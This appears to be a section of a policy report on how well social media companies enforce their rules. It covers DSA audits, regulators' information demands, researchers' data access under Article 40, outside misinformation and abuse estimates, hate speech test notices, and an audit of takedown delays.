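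Auditors checked how the 17 platforms sent statements of reasons to the Transparency Database. They cleared ten, found fault with five, and gave no verdict on Facebook or Instagram because of a European Commission investigation. A software bug had kept some of Apple's statements about App Store reviews out of the database, and Zalando had sent some of its statements weeks late.

X was one of the ten that passed, although its transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms and the database had no statements from X that mentioned automation. Zornetta infers that the auditor checked whether X sent statements, but not whether they were complete or accurate. Few auditors systematically compared a company's report with its database entries, so X's auditor passed the company despite having inside access, and academics later noticed the discrepancy in public data.

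### Fewer negative findings in 2025

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. Stripchat, a pornography service, received the only fully positive opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published their audits by December 2025.

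KPMG's analysis also gives the approximate share of negative conclusions on the main reporting duties.

| Duty | 2024 audits | 2025 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Report on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Report on disputes and suspensions | 36% | 24% |
| Send statements of reasons to the database | 26% | 14% |
| Report on moderators and on accuracy by language | 31% | 14% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks in percentages. In the first row, the drop from 31% to 22% is a drop from six of 19 services to five of 23. The six seem to include three that Zornetta describes as partly compliant, so people reading the same audits disagree on what counts as a failure.

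A positive conclusion doesn't guarantee accurate figures. KPMG's list of reasons for "positive with comments" conclusions includes missing accuracy figures for automated tools and mismatches between internal data and published reports. So some auditors found mismatches and still judged that the company had complied.

The totals can change sharply between rounds. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second, with the same auditor. Part of the increase may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

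Auditors also check other duties, some of which relate more directly to enforcement than the reports do. Auditors found that some services had not suspended repeat offenders as the DSA and their own policies required, and that others lacked the technology to track them. Nearly a quarter of conclusions on whether services gave priority to notices from trusted flaggers were negative, whereas no service had failed that duty the year before.

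The DSA also requires companies to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce their own terms, and in 2025 no service received a negative conclusion on this. According to KPMG, the conclusions rested mostly on processes and controls that auditors had examined under other articles. They therefore don't provide the proof of enforcement that transparency reports lack, because they reveal little about violations that never reached a moderator.

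By 1 December 2026, companies had published only some of the third round of audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) cautions that these audits and the accompanying risk assessments don't address whether companies keep users safe. For example, TikTok reports in its risk assessment that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the service.

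### Who chooses the auditor

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. To protect auditors' independence, the DSA bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company. An auditor also can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months. These rules don't prevent a company from replacing an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

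X may have changed auditors to avoid negative conclusions. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to issue negative conclusions on the duty to assess and reduce the risks a service creates. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that they might conflict with the outcome of the European Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is already investigating, and BDO did so for X.

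The group says this is because the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Auditors who follow this advice may give no conclusion on the duties where a regulator already suspects a breach.

The case against X's change of auditor is inconclusive. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, despite reaching no negative conclusion on any single duty. AliExpress, the only other service from the first round to change auditors, seems to have moved from KPMG to FTI. FTI has failed Pornhub on protecting minors two years in a row. But FTI also cleared X's statements of reasons, so a critical auditor can still miss a serious discrepancy.

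Albert notes that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG, whose clients included Amazon, AliExpress and TikTok, sells these audits and so has an interest in presenting them as useful. Anyone can check the counts in its analysis of the second round against the published audits, but its description of "steady improvement" deserves more caution.

### What the European Commission has done

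The Commission can make its own findings without waiting for an auditor. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent companies 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. The requests mostly concerned risk assessments, recommendation software, advertising and the protection of minors.

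The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, but the breaches concerned matters such as its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its takedown counts or accuracy figures. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The Commission's investigation of Meta does cover statements of reasons, so EY gave no verdict on them.

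The Commission has mostly taken a cooperative approach to the quality of moderation figures, through a common template and the December 2026 workshop. Germany was tougher in 2019, when it fined Facebook for counting too few complaints. Auditors have found errors in the figures, so the lack of a similar EU fine doesn't show that they are reliable.

### Regulators that ask their own questions

In its 2023 study of content moderation, Ofcom observed that most published data covers the violating content companies detect and what they do about it. Ofcom considered measures of exposure, such as prevalence, a valuable addition, but noted that they showed little about differences between age groups or countries, or about how often people saw content that came close to breaking a rule.

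Ofcom also described a variant of prevalence that counts only views of posts the company later removed. Twitter reported that such posts received less than 0.1% of all views in the second half of 2021, and that 71% of them had fewer than 100 views. These figures help show how early a company acts on the violations it catches, but they leave out the ones it misses. If the invented company's 1,000 removed posts had received 20,000 views before removal, this measure would be 0.002%, even though true prevalence was 0.05%.

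Ofcom can now use transparency notices to require better figures from the largest services, but in April 2026 it was still developing the first notices. According to its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025), Ofcom will publish its own conclusions from the companies' reports starting in 2028.

In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted the first of its quarterly reports on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content. These reports are a better test of enforcement than a takedown count, because they start from posts that X knew about and should have assessed. They still can't show how much hate and terror content goes unreported.

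Companies don't always answer regulators. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and another £30,000 for failing to respond to a legally binding request for information. A large company might rather pay a £30,000 fine than reveal an embarrassing number.

In 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked several companies how they dealt with child sexual exploitation. X left some answers blank, including one on how quickly it responded to reports, and eSafety fined it A$610,500. eSafety also formally warned Google for giving generic answers to specific questions and combining figures for separate services. Blank answers show which questions a company has been able to avoid in its voluntary reports, but they don't prove that it lacks the data or has something to hide.

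If the invented company chooses which metrics to give a regulator, the regulator will learn that the company's proactive rate is 97%. A regulator that writes its own questions could ask for an estimate of recall from a random sample of posts, and learn that recall is about 4.5%. If the company replied that it had never measured recall, the regulator would learn that the company didn't know how well it enforced its rules.

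A regulator's question has to be precise, though. The New Mexico court's order to Meta, for example, didn't define the detection rate. Tailored questions can also make companies harder to compare, whereas the DSA requires the same figures from all of them. The answers still come from the company, but an auditor with access to its internal records could verify them.

Ofcom is also collecting some evidence without relying on companies' answers. In August 2026, its researchers began using accounts and devices the regulator controls to observe how Instagram, Facebook, X and Telegram work, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026).

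## What can outside researchers measure with legal access to platform data?

An outside researcher could estimate the invented company's recall by labelling samples from the company's own lists of posts it removed and posts it left up. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal way to request such data from very large platforms. But by mid-September 2026, almost a year after the detailed rules took effect, regulators had not approved any request for internal data. Outside researchers therefore still work mostly with public data, which rarely include the posts a company removed.

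### Public data and internal data

Article 40(12) covers data that are already public, such as posts anyone can view. Researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities can use this route, according to *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. They apply directly to the platform, and *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, states that a regulator can't apply for them. Platforms can therefore still screen the people who want to study them, a problem *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) calls "independence by permission".

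Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, which might include user reports, the risk scores that classifiers assign, and records of removed posts. Only vetted researchers can get this data, and their requests go through a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The European Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025 and introduced them in *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The rules have applied since October of that year.

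Both routes are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU. The DSA doesn't define the term, but its examples include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or public health. Researchers using the internal route can also study whether a company's measures against these risks are adequate. Researchers should therefore be able to use either route to study how much illegal hate speech a platform misses, but probably not how well it enforces its rule against off-topic posts.

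### An application, step by step

Suppose researchers at a Dutch university want to know how much illegal hate speech the invented company misses, and the company has its EU headquarters in Ireland.

Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough, and explain in their application why other sources are inadequate. This is easy to explain because public data don't show what the company removed.

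Specifying the data is harder. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies expect a precise request, but researchers don't know what companies store. For example, TikTok's privacy policy mostly uses open-ended examples, introduced by "such as", to describe the data the company collects. Platforms must also publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, called these underdeveloped and highly superficial in a September 2026 talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

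The researchers then submit their application through an EU portal, setting out the research question, the risk they are studying, the data they need and the period it covers. They also need a data management plan, an assessment of the privacy risks and security that meets international standards. To compare three platforms, they would have to file three applications.

Researchers can apply to the Dutch regulator or the Irish one. The Dutch regulator would only make an initial assessment, because the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. For most very large platforms, that country is Ireland. The deciding regulator has about 80 working days. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" stating what data the company must provide and how. For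 sensitive data, researchers may have to work inside a secure computing environment instead of receiving a copy.

Under the DSA, the company can still ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. Mediation may follow. A company that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

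*Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that a company that gives researchers data must also supply documentation, including descriptions of how the data are structured and a log of changes. Without that documentation, researchers might not know whether "removed" included posts that users had deleted themselves.

### No approvals by September 2026

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and the spread of illegal content was among the most common subjects. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official confirmed on 20 May that nobody had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Weller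 told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications. Regulators often question applicants over several rounds before considering approval.

The official figures don't include the number of applications regulators refused, but *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one refused application. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included both content that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026, 16 weeks later.

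The application failed five of the seven criteria, even though two of the team's three members had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work. The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, partly because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. The regulator also wanted more evidence of their independence and data security, better reasons for the data and period they had chosen, and a clearer account of what they would publish.

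Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application as if it were for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure that needed help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. Their assessment of their own application is fair, but it doesn't explain why nobody else had succeeded by September. The procedure was new, much of the official guidance came out after the first applications, and a single national authority has to decide most applications.

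The lack of approvals hinders the checks proposed in earlier research. Tessa and colleagues' plan to compare statements of reasons with a platform's internal records requires either approved legal access to data or a regulator using its own powers.

X rejected about three-quarters of the applications it received for public data, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to conference notes on Snurblog. These rates don't show how much of a platform's data the successful applicants could see.

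### What the research tools leave out

Most platforms provide public data through a research API, which lets a researcher's software search for posts and download information about them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested how much of what users see is available through Meta's and TikTok's tools.

The researchers set up one automated account on Instagram and one on TikTok, and made both interact mainly with political content. The Instagram account scrolled through the Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the American presidential campaign. The TikTok account scrolled through the For You feed in early 2025, before the German election. Software saved everything the platforms sent to the accounts, more than 4,000 posts in total. The researchers then looked for the same posts through the official tools.

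*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that Meta's tool excluded accounts with too few followers, which alone left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts shown to the study's account. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of the missing posts had millions of views.

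The tools also left out information about the posts that remained. TikTok sent 186 pieces of information about a post to an ordinary user's browser but only 32 to researchers. For one Instagram post, the numbers were 236 and 100. Much of the missing information related to moderation, such as warning labels and signs that the platform was showing a post to fewer people. Meta limited researchers to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of very popular posts could use up that allowance.

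The results show that the gaps in the tools aren't random. Posts that a platform removed or demoted were among the hardest to find, and a study of enforcement needs those posts. The test can't measure what share of all posts the tools omit, because it used two accounts that followed politics. Both companies have also changed their definitions of public data several times since the test.

### The Commission's cases against X, Meta and TikTok

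The Commission has acted against all three companies over access to public data, but has fined only X. That fine, issued in December 2025, was €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access. X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly, set tight quotas and banned researchers from scraping (automatically collecting posts from its website). The decision also established that a platform can't use high prices to restrict research, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

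In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised free access to data, faster decisions and an end to its contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers. X has six months to carry out the plan and will then undergo an outside audit. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements, and the Commission clarified several points in response.

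X's plan refers to "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much that is. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X could keep its promises about applications and still provide a tool with gaps like those in Meta's and TikTok's. They suggest that the auditor compare what the tool returns with what users see, which would be much more useful than checking that X has an application form.

In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had both breached the duty, but it has not yet made a final decision. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok is violating Digital Services Act* describes the Commission's concern that burdensome procedures can leave researchers with partial or unreliable data. TikTok settled a separate case about its advertising archive that December, but the investigation into data access continued.

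Meta's settlement of 30 November 2026 covers how users report illegal content and appeal against removals. It does not cover researchers, and the finding that concerns them remains unresolved, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson, asked why other cases were taking so long, said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments.

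The companies mainly argue that the data are sensitive and that researchers might mishandle them. TikTok responded to the preliminary finding by saying that looser safeguards would put the DSA in direct tension with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Critics reply that platforms sell much the same data to businesses. X, for example, charged $5,000 a month for one level of access, which makes it hard to argue that those posts were too confidential for academics.

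That reply works well for public posts, but less well for internal data. A list of removed posts could contain intimate images shared without consent, or the home addresses of people being harassed, and a careless researcher could expose the victims again. Secure computing environments reduce this risk and still allow the research, so privacy is a better argument for controlling access than for refusing it.

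### Building an estimate from public data

Researchers can use public data to estimate how much of what people view on a topic, such as vaccines, is false or abusive.

| Stage | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Establishes which posts the research tool can return | Public posts that are still up |
| Search terms | Searches for words such as "vaccine" and "jab" | 20,000 posts with 2 million views |
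| Exposure weights | Draws 500 of those views at random, so popular posts count more | 500 views to check |
| Labelling | Has fact-checkers judge the post behind each view | 60 views of false claims |
| Interval | Calculates the share and its margin of error | 12%, or roughly 9–15% |

The team calculates the interval with the same formula a company uses for its own prevalence estimate. Like the company's interval, it accounts only for random variation in which views were sampled, not for the errors that each earlier stage can introduce.

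The search terms may miss the posts that matter most. People who expect moderators to remove their posts often use code words or misspellings, and the team can search only for the ones it knows. Broad terms, however, return many posts that merely mention vaccines, which lowers the percentage.

If the tool doesn't provide view counts, the team might weight posts by likes instead, which can distort its estimate. For example, if false posts attract twice as many likes per view as other posts, the estimate would be 21% instead of 12%.

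The frame does not include removed posts. If the company had removed some false posts about vaccines after they received a total of 100,000 views, including them would raise the share from 12% to about 16% (340,000 of 2.1 million views). Without them, the team would underestimate how much false content people had seen and could not credit the company for the removals.

### Misinformation in four countries

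Science Feedback, a French fact-checking organisation, led one such outside estimate, a project called SIMODS. Its first measurement, *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe on Very Large Online Platforms* (2025), compared six services in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. The project's partners searched for posts on subjects that often attract false claims, including health, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine. They drew a sample that gave more weight to posts with more views, and professional fact-checkers labelled the posts.

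| Platform | Estimated share of misinformation in the sample, weighted by views |
|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% |
| Facebook | about 13% |
| X | about 11% |
| YouTube | about 8% |
| Instagram | about 8% |
| LinkedIn | about 2% |

The TikTok result applies only to posts that matched the searches, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of what people watch there is false. If those posts made up 3% of views on TikTok, and no other posts contained misinformation, misinformation would account for 0.6% of all views.

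The differences between platforms are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the project used the same subjects and labelling method on every platform. The tenfold gap between TikTok and LinkedIn is too large to be chance, but the ranking could depend partly on how each platform runs searches and defines a view. The ranking also doesn't measure enforcement, because TikTok bans misinformation that could cause significant harm and so could leave up many of the false posts in the sample without breaking its own policy.

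### Abuse in comments to members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's June 2026 study of Facebook comments avoids some of these problems. It looked at comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, so it didn't depend on searches for a subject, and it compared the same kind of material before and after Meta changed its moderation in January 2025. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported that abuse had tripled.

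Most of the increase in abusive comments came from growth in the total number of comments. If the abusive share had stayed at 1.1%, the second period would have had about 61,000 abusive comments instead of 78,000. So roughly 37,000 of the extra 54,000 came from the growth in total comments, and the other 17,000 came from the rise in the abusive share to 1.4%.

The larger number matters to the politicians because each received far more abuse than before. The share is a better guide to enforcement, and it rose by a little over a quarter. That increase is unlikely to be chance in a sample this large, but it has several possible explanations.

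Looser enforcement is one possible cause of the increased hostility toward politicians after Meta's change. Politics may also have become angrier, as a new administration took office that same month. Meta also began recommending more political posts, which may have brought in strangers who were more hostile than a politician's usual followers. Comparing Meta with a service that had not changed its rules would help separate these causes, since the change of administration would have affected both.

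It also matters when the researchers collected the comments. If they collected both sets at the same time, Meta had had longer to remove abusive comments from the first period, which alone would make the second look worse. If they used software to identify abuse, its errors could have made the proportional increase look smaller. For example, if it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless comments in both periods, the true share of abuse would have risen from about 0.6% to 0.9%, an increase of about half.

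The study gives no view counts, and comments to 100 politicians are a tiny and unusual part of Facebook. The study is good evidence that these politicians faced more abuse, but weaker evidence that Meta's policy caused it.

### Why outside estimates rarely disprove a company's figure

The comment study and Meta's stable prevalence figure for hate speech can both be right. A sharp rise in abuse of politicians would hardly change an average across everything people view on Facebook, and Meta had also narrowed its definition of hate speech.

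The vaccine example has the same difficulty. The team found that 12% of views on the topic went to false claims, while the company reports that 0.05% of all views go to posts that break its rules. But 12% of the topic's 2 million views is 240,000, or 0.024% of the platform's billion views. The company's figure could be correct even if every false post broke a rule.

Outside researchers could show that a published prevalence figure is too low without taking a random sample. If a platform had one billion views in a given period, a prevalence of 0.05% would mean that 500,000 of them were views of violating posts. If researchers found posts that clearly broke the company's written rules and had 800,000 views between them in that period, the published figure would be too low, even if the researchers had missed other violations.

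This test is difficult on a real platform. The researchers would need the total number of views, which companies don't usually publish alongside prevalence, and the number of views each post received in that quarter. They would also have to apply the rules as the company's reviewers do. Meta's prevalence figure covers so many views that even a few hundred very popular violating posts might not receive more views than the total it implies for all violations.

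Internal data would remove most of these obstacles. A vetted researcher could have independent reviewers relabel the company's own sample of views. Any difference from the company's results would come from the labelling, because the views would be the same. This would need far less data than a new study of the whole platform, and might be easier to justify in an application for access.

### Scam ads and the searches regulators used

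All of these methods assume that a company doesn't adjust what researchers find. *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, a Reuters report from December 2025, describes internal Meta documents that give reason to doubt this. The documents concern the company's Ad Library, a public archive where anyone can search the adverts running on Facebook and Instagram. The DSA requires very large platforms to keep such an archive, according to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*.

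In 2024, Japanese regulators were concerned about scam adverts on Meta's services, many of them using celebrities' names. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to Reuters, employees realised that the regulators judged Meta's progress by searching the Ad Library, so they identified the keywords and celebrity names that people searched for most often, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making scams harder for regulators, investigators and journalists to find. Meta later added the method to a general plan for dealing with regulators elsewhere, including in the United States and parts of Europe.

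Meta replied that an advert deleted from the library also disappears from its services, so users saw fewer scams. That is true of the adverts it deleted, but the searches would still have made the improvement look larger than it was. Suppose the invented company is running 1,000 scam adverts, and regulators' usual searches find 100 of them. If the company deletes only those 100, the searches will find none, although 900 scam adverts are still running.

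The documents show that a company can learn which searches outsiders use and improve those results without solving most of the problem. Researchers can make this harder by changing their search terms and not announcing them in advance. A random sample of all the adverts in the archive would be safer still, because the company couldn't predict which ones the researchers would check. The documents concern one archive and one kind of content, so they don't prove that Meta altered the data it gives to academics.

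Regulators can demand internal information, so they don't have to rely on such searches. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these adverts had been shown billions of times in the EU. The Commission based its finding on public evidence, complaints and Meta's replies to its requests for information.

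## What do direct tests of enforcement find?

Outsiders can also test enforcement without a platform's internal data. The simplest way is to find posts that break the law or the platform's rules, report them and record what the company does. Some outsiders instead follow a sample of posts to see which disappear and when, or create accounts and record what the platform shows those accounts.

### Reporting posts and recording the response

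Suppose testers find 100 illegal threats on the invented platform and report them all, and a week later the company has removed 40. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30–50% for the removal rate.

This result covers violations that the company was told about and left up, which the takedown count and the proactive rate both omit. It doesn't measure recall, because the testers could report only threats that were still visible. Their sample excludes threats that the company's software had already caught and threats that the testers never found. The interval applies only to threats like the ones they chose. If they had picked coded threats instead of plain ones, the company might have removed 10.

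HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, describes a direct test in *Rights without reach* (2025). It reported 301 items to five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, after lawyers had checked that each was very likely illegal. The platforms removed fewer than half after a simple report. Internal complaints and outside dispute settlement raised the share removed to 57%.

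| Platform | Removed after a report or complaint, 2024 | Removed after a report or complaint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| X | 74% over both years | |

HateAid reported about 150 items a year, or roughly 30 per platform if it divided them evenly. With samples that small, a difference between two years has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Only Facebook's 34-point drop is clearly larger. It came after Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, although those rules don't change what is illegal.

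X did well in HateAid's test but badly in one by e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection organisation with trusted-flagger status. e-Enfance reported that nearly three in four of the items it flagged on X stayed online, compared with more than half on Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook. Both results can be right because HateAid mostly reported hate speech and insults, while e-Enfance's cases include accounts that humiliate girls and women by sharing their intimate images. Neither test can show which platform enforces its rules best overall.

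### Ten years of hate speech notices

The longest series of test notices comes from an EU code of conduct. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours, and other companies joined later. Organisations across the EU have since sent the companies test notices in periodic monitoring rounds.

| Round | Removed | Reviewed within 24 hours |
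|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| Late 2017 | 70% | over 81% |
| Published June 2020 | 71% | 90% |
| Spring 2021 | Lower than in 2020 | 81% |
| 2022 | about 64% | – |
| Late 2025, under a revised code | 60.6% | 57.7% |

The 2016 and 2020 figures come from Agence Europe, and the 2017 figures come from Wahl's (2018) *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive*. The 2021 results appear in eucrim's *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*.

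The companies clearly became better at handling these notices after 2016, but they knew what the rounds measured, so the improvement may not extend to reports from ordinary users. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes the latest result as a slight decline from 2022. However, the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that the method changed too much to compare the result with earlier rounds.

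In the 2025 round, 41 organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The platforms met the code's low target, which requires them to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours and sets no minimum for removals.

A platform can review notices quickly but remove little of the reported content, so its response time alone can make enforcement look better than it is. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarises tests by digiQ, a Slovak organisation. TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess notices of illegal content but left up nearly 80% of that content. Facebook took a median of 41 days. When expert organisations reported content through channels reserved for them, platforms removed over 85% of it.

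INACH (2026), the network of anti-hate organisations that coordinated the 2025 round, published its members' results by platform. "Trusted partners" here are organisations with a special reporting channel, not trusted flaggers under the DSA.

| Platform | Removed after an ordinary user's report | Removed after a trusted partner's report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 62% | 67% |
| Facebook | 60% | about 35% |
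| X | 53% | 53% |
| Instagram | 39% | 17% |
| YouTube | 27% | – |

Meta's lower removal rate for posts its partners reported is odd, and the opposite of what digiQ found in Slovakia. Organisations may have used the special channel for harder cases. INACH also found that X often hid a post in one country but left it visible elsewhere, so a tester in Spain might record a post as removed when a tester in France could still see it.

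### Do platforms behave better when they are being tested?

DigiQ ran another test in Slovakia before the official round, partly to find out whether platforms change their behaviour when they expect monitoring. According to INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism under Article 16*, Facebook removed 6.1% of the reported content and Instagram 12.1%, and neither reviewed any notice within 24 hours. In INACH's data from a few weeks or months later, Facebook removed 60% of the content reported by ordinary users and Instagram 39%.

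That gap is consistent with Meta trying harder during the official round, but language could also explain much of it. INACH's members reported that platforms took down none of the Maltese-language content they flagged, even when the members supplied translations. Slovak moderation may also be weaker than the European average, and INACH's totals leave out digiQ's notices. To separate the two explanations, the same organisation would have to report similar Slovak posts before and during an official round.

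### Disputed labels and hand-picked samples

Platforms object that monitors sometimes report legal posts or use the wrong form. The European Commission notes that every platform tested in 2025 except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken. Many of the mistakes involved use of the wrong reporting channel.

These exclusions can change the result a lot. TikTok received 362 notices, and only 241 counted as valid. Digital Policy Alert gives removal rates of 83.8% for special channels and 67.7% for ordinary ones, both higher than INACH's figures for TikTok. If the official rates cover only valid cases, and TikTok removed none of the others, it removed between 45% and 56% of everything the monitors sent. Leaving out a notice is fair if the post was legal, but less so if the post was illegal and the monitor merely picked the wrong form, since ordinary users make that mistake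 too.

Disputed labels matter less in a careful test. If 15 of the 100 threats on the invented platform turned out to be legal, and all 40 that it removed were illegal, the removal rate would rise from 40% to 47% (40 of 85). The revised code has a procedure for settling such disputes. According to *Something Old, Something New*, it also allows the suspension of monitors whose findings platforms have disputed considerably. This discourages careless reporting but could also discourage monitors from reporting borderline cases.

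The other objection is that testers choose their samples by hand, and HateAid agrees that its results aren't representative. That is a good reason not to apply the 57% figure to all illegal content on these platforms, but it doesn't explain why about 130 items that lawyers considered illegal were still online after HateAid had used the available remedies.

Companies' own figures for complaints look even worse than the test results. In late 2019, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube acted on only 16–26% of complaints under Germany's NetzDG law, while the EU round published the following June found that companies removed 71% of the hate speech reported to them. Both can be accurate, because ordinary users complain about many legal posts, whereas the EU monitors try to report only illegal ones. A low rate of action is therefore poor evidence of weak enforcement when it comes from ordinary complaints,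 and much better evidence when lawyers have checked the posts.

### Removal after most of the views

A test that records only whether a post was removed can make slow enforcement look successful. Suppose a threat on the invented platform would get 1,000 views if nobody removed it, most of them on the first day.

| Company removes the post after | Views before removal | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|
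| 1 hour | 100 | 90% |
| 6 hours | 400 | 60% |
| 1 day | 800 | 20% |
| 1 week | 980 | 2% |
| 1 month | 1,000 | 0% |

Each row adds one removal to the takedown count. Published response times don't show the difference either, because companies usually measure them from when someone reports the post. If a user reported this threat after six and a half days and the company removed it 12 hours later, the company would report a 12-hour response time, even though the threat would already have received 98% of its views.

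In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied this effect on Facebook around the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They followed more than 2 million posts from 2,551 American news sources and identified 10,811 that had been removed. About 90% of all engagement, such as likes, comments and shares, came within 30 hours of posting. Before the attack, removals prevented only 21% of the engagement they predicted the removed posts would otherwise have received. About a week after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, which prevented less than 1%.

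Edelson later developed a related measure called "prevented dissemination", which uses machine learning to predict how far a post would have spread if it had stayed up (Northeastern Global News, 2025). Both measures depend on the accuracy of their predictions, and neither counts posts that people decided not to write because they feared removal. But both come closer to the purpose of moderation than a takedown count does.

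### The audit of takedown delays

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, combined platforms' records with a simulation. They collected the statements of reasons from 2024 in which five platforms gave illegality as the ground for their decision, and measured the time from posting to removal. They left out X because its data looked suspicious. They then fitted a curve that assumes a post has the same chance of removal every day:

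Share of posts still up after *t* days = e^(−*t*/τ)

Here τ is the average delay in days. The last column of the table applies the formula to a single day.

| Platform | Statements | Estimated average delay (τ) | Removed within a day, according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 15% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 3% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 1% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 0.7% |
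| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 0.3% |

The simulation had about 10,000 accounts, connected in the same way as a sample of real Twitter users. At each step, an account could post something new, share a post from its feed or do nothing. When the simulated platform removed an illegal post, it vanished from every feed. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removals and 70 times for each set of conditions with removals.

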